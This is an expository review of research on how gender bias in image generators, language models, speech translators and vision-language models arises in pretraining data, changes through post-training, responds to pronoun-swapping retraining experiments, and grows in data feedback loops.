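Some of these are among the largest differences in the study. Women's share of supervisors fell by at least 46 points, so the small averages don't mean that the model matched its data for every job. The training figures include captions that state gender, which could account for part of the change but is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The researchers say that the behaviour needs more study.

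The wording of the prompt mattered just as much for some jobs that stayed in the analysis. With gendered captions removed and similar captions selected, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" an occupation and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" an occupation. Only the second figure was statistically significant. Women made up 82.5% of generated surgeons with the first wording and 15.6% with the second, compared with 30.2% of surgeons in the training pictures.

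Women made up 17.6% of the training pictures of mechanics. Applying the marking rates to that figure gives about 9% women among pictures whose captions don't state gender. Three of the four prompts produced less than 2% women, so for those prompts the correction reduces the apparent amplification but doesn't eliminate it. The fourth, "A photo of a mechanic at work", produced 35.3%, far above both figures.

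### Possible sources of the remaining skew

Training image models without text can help narrow down the causes of bias. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, using no captions, prompts or guidance. One of their datasets, CelebA, has more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces with labels for 40 traits. They generated 10,000 faces, ran the same classifier on these and on real faces held back from training, and compared how often each trait appeared.

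For traits with a clear dividing line, including "male", the average difference was 0.71 percentage points. For traits that are a matter of degree, such as "young" and "smiling", it was 3.25 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the larger difference to the classifier. Many faces lie close to its border between young and old, so a slight change in the pictures can change how it labels many of them.

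These results suggest that learning to remove noise does not by itself greatly change the gender balance. But the study counted one trait at a time, on a narrow set of faces, and did not test links between traits, such as gender and occupation. Smaller models also shifted the shares more than large ones. The remaining skew in Stable Diffusion could still come from its image network, though the parts that Zhang and colleagues removed are more likely sources.

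Roos and colleagues showed that guidance can raise or lower the skew in a model's output. They did not try to determine whether Stable Diffusion amplified the bias in LAION's images of lawyers, because they judged that finding comparable captions would be too complex.

The CLIP encoder that processes the prompt may also contribute to the bias, and Seshadri and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of LAION. In *LightFair* (2025), researchers measured how much closer CLIP placed each of 80 job titles to pictures of one gender than to pictures of the other. The larger the difference, the more the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for that job were skewed toward one gender. When they adjusted the encoder to even out the distances, the pictures became more balanced.

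The adjustment shows that changing the encoder can reduce the bias, but it doesn't show that the encoder caused it, since the new encoder might be compensating for a skew in the image network. The researchers also report that the image network enlarged the encoder's bias for six occupations. This is weaker evidence, because they measured distances between texts before the network and between pictures after it, and these distances may not be on the same scale.

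CLIP may have learned from its own captions to name race or gender only for some people. Balestri cites work by Wolfe and Caliskan in which CLIP tended to match white and male faces with the plain word "person" and other faces with labels that named their race or gender. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, found a weaker version of this pattern. CLIP preferred "a photo of a person" to "a photo of a white person" for 51% and 54% of white faces in two collections, but only 33% in a third. If the encoder already treats an unlabelled person as a man, it could pass "a mechanic" to the image network with a male bias that counting LAION's captions would not reveal.

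### Newer models and newer captions

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the full comparison for the image models of 2026, and some recent work still uses the older numbers without the correction. The 2026 survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* illustrates amplification with engineers, saying that women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and about 10% in the output. Seshadri and colleagues used that example to make the opposite point, because women were also 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions didn't state gender. Even this simplifies their results, since women were at most 2.6% of the engineers that version 1.4 drew with any of the four prompts. Gupta and Brown use "bias amplification" for the gap between a model's output and the US workforce, but that gap can't show whether training enlarged a skew in the data.

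The correction may also work differently for newer models, because software now writes many of their captions. A vision-language model wrote the captions for the training pictures of *i1* (2026), an open image model, with up to five per picture in one experiment. An automatic captioner might call every woman "a woman" and every man "a man", which would end the uneven marking of gender found in LAION. It would also leave few captions that resemble a request for "a mechanic", so the image model would have little direct evidence about what to draw when the user doesn't specify gender.

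Some systems now rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, and this step can also introduce gender. If the rewriting model changes "a mechanic" to "a man in oily overalls leaning over an engine", the image model will draw a man, and comparing the picture with the image model's training data would miss the cause. Researchers would need to record the rewritten prompt and compare its gender words with those in the training captions.

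## Following gender bias in text from dataset to finished chatbot

Testing a finished chatbot can't show whether it learned in pretraining or in post-training to make every nurse a woman. Meta has released Llama models from before and after post-training, so anyone can measure what post-training changed, but it has not released the text that the base models learned from. For its fully open OLMo models, the Allen Institute for AI has published the Dolma dataset, the base model trained on it, and the post-trained versions. A researcher can therefore compare how often "engineer" appears with words for women in Dolma and in text from each version of the model, and see at which stage the figure changes.

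### From Dolma to three versions of OLMo

*How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) traced gender bias across 220 occupations from the dataset to the finished chatbot. The model it tested, OLMo 7B, is small and old by current standards, so later models may behave differently.

The researchers sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each occupation and searched for sentences containing the job title and any of 30 gendered words, such as "she", "husband" and "niece". They discarded texts with words for both genders or for neither. They then prompted the base model and two post-trained versions to write about the same occupations. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) version had been trained on example answers. The Instruct version had also been trained on preference judgments generated by another model.

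Each version received 23 prompts per occupation under four sampling settings. Thaler and colleagues report over 16 million responses, but the 50 responses they describe for each combination would total only about 3 million. Either number is large enough that chance is a minor concern.

In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. For most occupations, women's share was lower in Dolma than in the US workforce.

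To summarise the skew, the researchers used a stereotype score. With two genders and an even split as the reference distribution, it comes down to

stereotype score = average over occupations of |women's share − 0.5|

The score is 0 if every occupation is evenly split and 0.5 if each one belongs entirely to one gender.

| Text | Stereotype score | Average change in women's share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|
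| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B base | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

Occupations with more women in Dolma also had more women in the base model's text, whatever the prompt or sampling setting, but the model leaned further towards men overall. The Instruct version made women the majority in most occupations. It had the same score as Dolma because the score counts a lean towards women the same as a lean towards men.

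Post-training did not raise women's share equally everywhere:

| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Transportation | −11.2 | +2.6 | +22.2 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
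| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |

(Figures are changes from Dolma in percentage points.)

These changes and the scores for each sector imply that women's share in architecture and engineering rose from about 19% in Dolma to about 70% in the Instruct version, while their share in construction rose only from about 13% to around a quarter. The finished model therefore wrote about far more women but kept the old divide between care work and manual work.

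### Whether the base model really amplified the skew

Thaler and colleagues interpret the base model's 8.5-point drop as amplification, but marking could explain some of it. Their list of gendered words includes "female" and "woman", so a sentence about "a female mechanic" adds to the count for women in Dolma. The prompts never state a gender, so the counts in Dolma and the model's outputs are not directly comparable, as with image captions.

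Marking should have the opposite effect in jobs held mostly by women. In the base model, women's share fell in 21 of the 22 sectors and rose only in cleaning. This is weak evidence against marking as the whole explanation, because few sectors in Dolma lean female.

Counting errors could also exaggerate the drop. "She phoned an electrician" counts as a female mention of an electrician, even if the electrician is a man. Such sentences make male-dominated jobs look more balanced in Dolma than they are. A gendered word in the model's continuation of "The electrician works" is more likely to refer to the electrician.

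Sampling may have contributed too, because three of the four settings favoured likely words. Prompt type and sampling setting together explained only 2.2% of the variation in the base model's results, but occupations differ so widely that this could still allow a shift of a few points. A fairer test of amplification would use sentences from Dolma as prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues did with image captions.

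The comparison between the base model and the later versions has a different weakness because the prompts differed. The base model received unfinished sentences, such as "On a typical day, the" followed by a job title, while the SFT and Instruct versions were asked to describe a specific person, so some of the change may come from the prompts. The SFT and Instruct versions, however, received the same prompts and differ only in preference training, and women's share was 16.6 points higher in the Instruct version. This is the study's clearest evidence that post-training changes gender bias.

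### Places in pretraining text

*SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison from jobs to places. It asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 urban places, repeating each question 30 times. Depending on the model, the answers clearly favoured one gender for 32 to all 62 of the places. Models tended to associate kitchens and beauty salons with women, and garages and sports fields with men. Results were similar across models, with correlations above 0.6 between every pair.

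The researchers then searched C4 for sentences that mentioned each place and a gendered word. Words for men are more common overall, so they adjusted the counts:

rate = sentences with the place and the gender's words / all of that gender's words in the sample for that place

women's score = women's rate / (women's rate + men's rate)

If the rate for kitchens were 6% for women's words and 4% for men's, the women's score would be 0.6. The adjustment corrects for the general shortage of women, so the score measures association rather than representation.

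In C4, words for women appeared disproportionately with private places, and words for men with public or traditionally masculine ones. This fits the models' answers about kitchens and garages, but only one of the six models, Microsoft's Phi-3, clearly linked women with private places overall. C4 is also only a stand-in for the models' own training data, so Su and colleagues claim to show trends, not causes. Correlating the C4 scores with the models' answers across all 62 places would be more convincing than matching the strongest examples.

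They also compared Llama 3 before and after post-training. The base model favoured men for every place. Post-training moved some places towards women but left the main associations largely intact. However, the question always named men first in this test, and naming women first changed the post-trained model's answers by an average of 55 percentage points. The base model's preference for men may therefore be partly a preference for the first option.

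Preference training often relies on a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human raters. Su and colleagues tested two reward models, and both gave higher scores to "women" for kitchens and to "men" for garages. The two agreed on 52 of the 62 places tested. Training a chatbot with either one could reinforce the associations from pretraining. But both reward models are built on Llama models, so they may have inherited those associations instead of learning them from raters.

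The paper's claim that models exaggerate real differences is less persuasive. Men are about a third of nursing home residents in the United States, but the models gave "men" an average probability of only 2.2%. The models had been asked which gender was *more likely* to be there, and the correct answer is always "women", even if women are only 51% of residents.

### Speech translation and a masculine default

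A study of speech translation found that models do not simply copy the balance of genders around each word in their training data. The English sentence "I have become a student" does not indicate the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation has to use either the masculine "diventato" or the feminine "diventata" for "become". In that study, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) examined systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. They chose systems trained on a single open dataset so they could count both forms of every word.

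On average, the masculine form made up 68–71% of a word's occurrences in the data. But when the main system chose a feminine form, that form was the rarer one in 86–92% of cases. Conti and colleagues conclude that such systems learn that masculine forms are more common in general, rather than copying the frequencies of individual words.

The speaker's voice explains much of this result. It carries information about gender, as the name does in "Maria is a mechanic", and the system chose the correct form for 77–81% of the feminine terms. A model that uses such information should depart from the average frequencies, so the result is weak evidence about prompts that give no clue to gender.

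In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the audio with zeros, so the output depended only on the decoder, the part of the system that writes the translation. In the main system, the decoder gave masculine forms an average probability of 74–81%, higher than their share of the data. For example, "diventato" made up 57% of the relevant occurrences, but in one sentence the decoder gave it a probability of 85%. In the other design they tested, which was trained on the same dataset, the average was 63–64%, lower than the share in the data.

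The main system also seems to treat masculine forms as the default. Hiding the most influential parts of the audio reversed 61% of the feminine choices in Spanish but only 19% of the masculine ones.

A similar default could explain why OLMo's base model wrote about fewer women in nearly every sector. Construction lost women, but it would have moved towards the average and gained them if the model had only blurred the differences between occupations. A general lean towards men, added to what the model had learned about each job, fits better, though marking and counting errors could produce some of the same pattern.

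### Pictures of people whose gender is hidden

Models that answer questions about pictures tend to assume people are male, and neither post-training nor simple counts easily explain why. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated pictures of workers in 15 occupations with their faces hidden and tested four models on them. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost always avoided gender. When asked to guess the gender, all four usually answered "male", even for jobs held mostly by women. They called 88–97% of the hairdressers and 72–97% of the babysitters male. Makeup artist was the only occupation that all four usually called female.

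The researchers also measured associations inside the models. These models divide a picture into patches and process them through a series of layers. At each layer, they compared the numbers representing each patch with those for a balanced list of gendered words, and checked whether the 20 closest words were mostly male or female. For firefighters, a male association lasted to the final layer. For florists and hairdressers, a female association built up in the middle layers, then fell sharply before the model answered.

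The base version of one model, Qwen2-VL, showed a milder form of the same pattern. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened the asymmetry without creating it, although the researchers compared only this pair of versions.

When the researchers entered an occupation's name without a picture, the female association grew in the last layers instead of collapsing. They conclude that the bias originates in the vision encoder, the network that converts pictures into numbers for the language model. The comparison shows that the collapse depends on having a picture. But the collapse happens in layers after the encoder, so the comparison doesn't prove that the encoder is the source.

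Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that frequencies in the data can explain the male default, because it extends to occupations whose training data is not mostly male. But they did not count training pictures. Pictures of people in heavy clothing or seen from behind might show mostly men, whatever the job. Forcing a model to guess can also turn a slight lean toward one gender into a nearly unanimous answer.

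In one of their experiments, changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male association, and dressing a nurse in pink scrubs instead of blue more than doubled the female association. This suggests a kind of indirect association that counting the words around a job title would miss.

### More women, in the same order

Like OLMo, other models also write mostly about women after post-training. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations. They repeated each request 75 times and inferred gender from the character's name, a method that agreed with human labels for 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

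The researchers then ranked the occupations by gender and compared the order with US workforce figures and with ratings from an earlier study in which people judged how male or female each job seemed. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of jobs in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. Tau averaged 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the workforce figures. If ties are ignored, the models' rankings therefore matched people's stereotypes on about 82% of pairs and the workforce on about 78%.

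The difference is small, but it was in the same direction in all ten models. This would be expected if the models learned about jobs from what people write about them, which reflects stereotypes as well as actual employment.

Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to post-training, partly because 82% of the stories written by GPT-2 XL, which was released before such training became common, had a male protagonist. This comparison is weak because GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size, age and pretraining data. The two post-trained versions of OLMo are much more closely matched.

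### Who appears and how the model describes them

A model can write about more women without changing how it describes them. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 for biographies and character profiles in 63 occupations. On average, most of the people described were women, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 wrote about more women than GPT-3.5 did. Women's share changed little in manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter, but it rose in jobs where they were already the majority, so the models were not simply moving towards balance.

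For each occupation, the researchers found the words that distinguished the women's profiles from the men's. They did the same for profiles the models wrote from prompts that specified gender, then measured how close in meaning the two sets of words were. The words that distinguished women's profiles when the prompt left gender open resembled those that distinguished them when the prompt specified it. On average, this resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5.

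Words about empathy, care and appearance were distinctive of women in more occupations than they were of men. The same was true of words about resilience and inspiration. Mickel and colleagues object to these words, which may sound like praise, because they present unfair treatment as something for women to overcome by their own efforts. Golf and basketball were associated with men and yoga with women. Words about family were more typical of men, the reverse of the usual stereotype.

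*SPAGBias* also found this gap in very short stories that GPT-4 wrote about one person in a given place. Men performed the action about 80% of the time, and women about 50%.

Mickel and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately increased the number of women but did less to change how the models describe them. They cannot confirm this because OpenAI has not explained how it trained the models. The models could have learned these descriptions from pretraining text and kept them through post-training, or raters could have rewarded profiles of empathetic, inspiring women.

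### Biases that run the other way

Some chatbot biases are hard to explain as copies of web text. For *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a young child. Most pairs had a feminine and a masculine version, such as playing with a doll or with a Superman figure. The researchers asked three OpenAI models to imagine the writer of each sentence and measured how often the answers departed from the stereotype, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

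| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The models nearly always attributed the feminine sentences to girls, but they also attributed many of the masculine ones to girls. Even when the child described drawing themself as a boy, GPT-3.5 attributed the sentence to a girl in nine out of ten cases. When the researchers questioned these answers, the model's replies included diversity as a reason in five of the nine cases. The asymmetry was smaller in the newer models.

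Fulgu and Capraro also asked GPT-4 whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Abusing a woman scored 1 and abusing a man 4.2. The gender difference for torture was not statistically significant. In a more detailed story, violence by a woman against a man scored 6.4, compared with 1.75 for violence by a man against a woman. But when asked directly to rank the same kinds of acts, GPT-4 did not distinguish by gender. Indirect questions can reveal a bias that direct ones miss, much as Muslim names produced violent completions even when the word "Muslim" no longer did.

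They attribute the difference to post-training because it was large for abuse and harassment, which are central to debates about gender equality, but not for torture. This is plausible, but they didn't test a base model. Web pages about abusing or harassing women probably condemn it more often than pages about torture mention gender, so a model could have learned the same distinction in pretraining.

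### What pretraining explains and what later stages add

Across these studies, pretraining mostly determines which jobs have more women than others, while post-training changes how many women appear overall. The preference-training formula given earlier shows how both could be true. If raters gave every story about a woman the same bonus, whatever her job, training would multiply the odds of a female character by the same factor for each job. A bonus of 1.8β would multiply the odds by about 6. Jobs with 10%, 40% and 70% women would then have 40%, 80% and 93%, so every job would gain women but the order of the jobs would stay the same.

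OLMo only partly fits this account. Between Dolma and the Instruct version, the odds of a worker being a woman rose about tenfold in architecture and engineering but only about twofold in construction. Mickel and colleagues found a similar exception for manual jobs in commercial models. Raters may have favoured women mainly in professional roles, or the post-training data may have contained few plumbers and carpenters of either gender. Thaler and colleagues did not analyse OLMo's post-training data, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

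The evidence that pretraining sets the order is strongest for OLMo's base model, because it had only been pretrained. But that evidence is a correlation, and as with the image models, counts from a different dataset might have predicted the results almost as well. To find out whether the gender balance around particular jobs in Dolma causes the bias, researchers have to change that balance and train OLMo on the edited text.

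## Experiments that change the data and retrain the model

To test whether a pattern in the data causes a bias, researchers train one copy of a model on the original text and another on text in which they have changed one thing, then compare the two:

effect of the edit = bias after the edited text − bias after the original text

If everything else stays the same, any difference between the two models comes from the edit or from chance. To reduce computation, researchers usually restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and repeat one stretch of training. Both runs must start from the same checkpoint and, apart from the edit, process the same documents in the same order, because the order may itself affect how biased the model becomes. They also need the same optimiser state. The optimiser is the part of the training program that adjusts the model's parameters, and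 it uses running averages from recent steps to set the size of each adjustment. If one run restarted without those averages, its parameters would change differently for reasons unrelated to the edit.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) controlled all of this and still got different results from identical runs. They attribute the differences to the way training divides its calculations among many processors, so they repeated every run and compared averages. They also point out that an edit can reveal one cause of a behaviour that has others. For example, an edit that reduces a bias by a third may have changed one of several causes.

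### Swapping pronouns late in training

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first large experiments of this kind. The Pythia language models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same public data in the same order. The team released 154 checkpoints for each model, along with tools for identifying exactly which text the model had been trained on by each checkpoint.

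Researchers took four models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, back to the point where 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the training data, remained. They replaced the masculine pronouns in that text with feminine ones and repeated the rest of the training. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried editing the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

The main test was WinoBias, a collection of sentences about people in stereotypically male or female jobs. In one, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The edit lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model then picked the stereotypical pronoun less than half the time.

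The second test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two similar sentences. Bias also fell on this test at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started with more of it. The models did only marginally worse on a general test of word prediction. But the CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the models were changing or the test was unreliable.

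Part of the WinoBias result may reflect a general preference for "her", which a model could develop after training on billions of tokens with few masculine pronouns. If half of the test sentences concern stereotypically female jobs, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5 and look unbiased, even if it still associated movers with men more than it did librarians. Such a preference can't easily explain the largest model's score, which was below 0.5. For the smaller models, the experiment is better evidence about the overall number of feminine pronouns than about the link between a gender and a particular job.

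### Swapping pronouns near particular jobs

Nadkarni and colleagues edited only documents that mentioned particular jobs. They used OLMo 2, a newer family of open models than the OLMo 7B whose output followed the counts in Dolma, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their test also came from WinoBias, but they used 783 pairs of sentences and asked a different question. One sentence reads: "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The other has "he" in place of "she". The model has to say which of the two people the pronoun refers to, and the answer is the developer both times. The measure of bias was

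bias = accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype − accuracy when it does not

The researchers picked out the pairs that a checkpoint got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other. They then searched the text used to train the model between the previous checkpoint and this one for documents mentioning the jobs in those pairs. In these documents, they changed every pronoun of the stereotypical gender to the other gender, using a program that analyses grammar to decide whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". Starting from the previous checkpoint, they retrained the model on the full stretch of text, three times with the edits and three times without.

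An invented document about a developer shows what the rule does:

| Original | Edited |
|---|---|
| The developer checked his code twice. The mistake was his, he admitted, and his brother said he had seen it coming. | The developer checked her code twice. The mistake was hers, she admitted, and her brother said she had seen it coming. |

The brother has become "she" as well, because the rule doesn't check whom a pronoun refers to. Even so, the edits changed less than 1% of the tokens:

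| Jobs targeted | Model | Test pairs | Documents edited | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 1 billion | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Mostly male | 7 billion | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Mostly female | 1 billion | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Mostly female | 7 billion | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The gap in accuracy shrank in both models and for both sets of jobs. It shrank more in the smaller model, which was more biased to begin with. A general preference for "she" could not have produced this result, because the sentence supplies the pronoun and the model chooses which person it refers to. The edits also replaced "he" with "she" only for the mostly male jobs, and replaced "she" with "he" for the mostly female ones.

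The choice of test pairs could have distorted the result, because a checkpoint might have failed on some of them by chance, and part of the gap would then disappear in any new run. Nadkarni and colleagues corrected for this by comparing runs on the edited text with new runs on the original text. The results for the larger model are less certain because they rest on only 29 and 18 pairs.

This is the most direct evidence that the pronouns in documents about a job affect how a language model treats that job. Some of the gap remained, so it does not show that the pronouns account for all of the bias.

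### Learning that survives without direct co-occurrence

The same team's experiments on facts suggest where the rest could come from. They collected statements such as "The capital city of France is Paris" and found those that OLMo 2 first got right at a particular checkpoint and kept getting right afterward. In the training text just before that checkpoint, they then replaced every document that contained both names, such as France and Paris, with unrelated documents.

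The model learned fewer of these facts, but its accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than if it had always guessed the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned either name, which was 17.3 to 43.7% of the documents. Documents that mentioned both names made up 0.5 to 4.7%. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the model does not explain the drop.

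Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several other ways the model could have learned to link Paris with France. The two may have appeared together in earlier training data. The model may have combined documents, for instance one that places the Louvre in Paris and another that places it in France, or learned from terms that it represents similarly. A gender bias could survive a pronoun swap for the same reasons, including indirect association through words such as "garage".

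### What the pronoun experiments leave untested

The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and the edits covered short stretches of training. In OLMo 2, these were 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, all near the beginning of pretraining. Both teams tested their models right after training on the edited text, so the bias might return after more training on ordinary text. Larger edits are possible. Nadkarni and colleagues describe an earlier study of factual knowledge in which Kandpal's team removed 30% of a pretraining dataset and trained a new model from scratch.

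The tests were also narrow. A model that correctly identifies a female developer in a sentence may still make nearly every developer a man when it writes a story. The experiments used base models, and post-training could enlarge, hide or reverse the edit's effect.

Pronouns are easier to edit than words about religion or class. "She" can replace "he" in almost any sentence, but replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in an article about Ramadan produces nonsense, and no pair of words consistently distinguishes rich people from poor ones. Replacing whole documents, as in the experiments on facts, may suit religion and class better. Researchers could find the documents that mention both Muslims and violence, replace them with unrelated documents of the same length, retrain the model, and count how many of a thousand completions of "Two Muslims walked into a" are violent. If they replaced only hostile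 commentary in one run and only factual war reporting in another, they could tell whether prejudice or skewed coverage contributed more. For class, they could replace charity appeals about Nigeria and count how many Nigerian characters the retrained model still described as poor.

### Tracing an output to single documents

Researchers who edit data need a guess about which documents matter. Training-data attribution works in the opposite direction. It starts with an output and estimates which training documents did most to produce it. The best-known methods use influence functions, which estimate the effect of a document without retraining:

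influence = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g lists how much the loss on a piece of text changes as each parameter changes, and H describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves around the model's current parameters. A large positive result means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the output more likely. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have about 49 billion billion entries.

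Nadkarni and colleagues cite evidence that such methods sometimes find relevant documents no better than a keyword search, and that they can give high scores to documents that do not contain the information in question. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation and also works on open-ended text. It creates two versions of the model, one adjusted to lower the loss and the other to raise it, and compares their losses on each training passage. Its estimates agreed strongly with the results of retraining models from scratch.

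Checking attributions in this way takes a lot of computing. The checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. Without such checks, the result can depend on which attribution method is used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a developer whose model had insulted a religious group could choose a method that traced the insult to a few obscure web pages.

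Attribution probably works better for some biases than for others. If a model invents a caste or repeats an unusual slur, a few pages may be responsible. A habit of calling mechanics "he" more likely comes from millions of ordinary sentences, each with a tiny effect, so a list of the ten most influential documents would explain little. Adding up the influence scores for each type of text, such as news articles, novels and forum posts, might be more informative. Even these totals would not show how to fix the data, since the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out.

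### When models learn from generated text

Developers also change their training data unintentionally, because the web now contains text and pictures made by earlier models. If those outputs are more skewed than the data the earlier models were trained on, the next model starts from more skewed data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) recount in *Data Feedback Loops* that Google researchers began watermarking their system's translations because they worried it would learn from them.

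A small simulation of the loop assumes that 70% of human-written stories about mechanics use "he", and that each model learns the proportion in its training data exactly. The first model trains on human stories, and each later model trains on stories written by the previous one. In one case, those stories are mixed half and half with human stories. The table shows how often each model writes "he".

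| Model | Temperature 1, generated stories only | Temperature 0.5, generated stories only | Temperature 0.5, half human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| Second | 70% | 97% | 92% |
| Third | 70% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Fourth | 70% | 100% | 96% |

At a temperature of 1, the loop doesn't change the share on average. At 0.5, each model exaggerates the pattern in its training data, and the next model learns from the exaggerated output. Including human stories in the training data limits this effect. In the last column, the share in the second model's training data is 77%, halfway between 70% and 84%, and the low temperature raises it to 92% in the model's output. The share eventually settles at about 96%.

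Small groups can disappear from a model's stories even at a temperature of 1. If 2% of stories mention a small religious community and the next model is trained on only 100 stories, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 will mention it. In that case, a model that copies its data exactly would never write about that community again unless new human stories were added to the training data.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on this kind of growth. Suppose that each round adds m new examples from people and k from the latest model, and that a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ. However long the loop runs, the bias can then move away from that of the original human data by at most

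(m + k)/m × δ

The limit is 5δ if models supply 80% of the new examples and 2δ if they supply half. A model that adds at most 2 percentage points of bias could therefore drift by up to 10 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

They tested this on the pictures in which Zhao and colleagues had first measured bias amplification, using a model that labels the activity in a photograph and the people doing it. For activities where 60 to 80% of the labels were female, the average was about 70%, but the first model already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of the feedback loop, that figure was 97% when the model had labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when it had labelled half. The skew towards men also grew for activities with more men. Most of the exaggeration appeared before the loop began, and the loop added a few more points.

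In other tests, the bias hardly changed. When half of the pictures in a dataset showed dogs, 90 rounds of retraining raised the share that the model labelled as dogs by less than a percentage point. Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2 complete sentences from the web, 23% of which were toxic. When the software sampled from the model's probabilities, 14.5% of the completions were toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text instead, the share fell to 11.5%, which widened the existing gap between the model's text and the original sentences.

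*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) studied chains of image generators, each trained on pictures from the one before, along with classifiers trained on their predecessors' labels. The generators' output drifted towards the majority group. In one experiment with celebrities' faces, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared. Such harm appeared even when the original dataset was unbiased. Choosing training batches that represented every group reduced the harm.

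### Newer evidence on when the bias grows

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies it had written. They started with 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new ones, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or by imitating three examples. In some runs, each round of training continued from the previous round's model. In others, each round restarted from the same earlier model, so the effects of training did not build up.

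To measure bias, they had each model read real biographies and choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession:

gender gap = √[average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²]

After training on the human biographies, the gap was 13.2 percentage points, and the model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing earns about 25%. Five rounds of generated text changed both figures:

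| How training proceeded | How the model wrote | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds | MMLU after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from the last model | From real openings | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued from the last model | From three examples | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Started again each round | From real openings | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Started again each round | From three examples | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

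In all four settings, the gap rose in the first round, when the MMLU score had fallen by less than two points. A developer who watched only general test scores could therefore miss the growing bias. Some changes for single professions were large. When training continued and the model wrote from real openings, it went from recognising male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses to 43 points less often.

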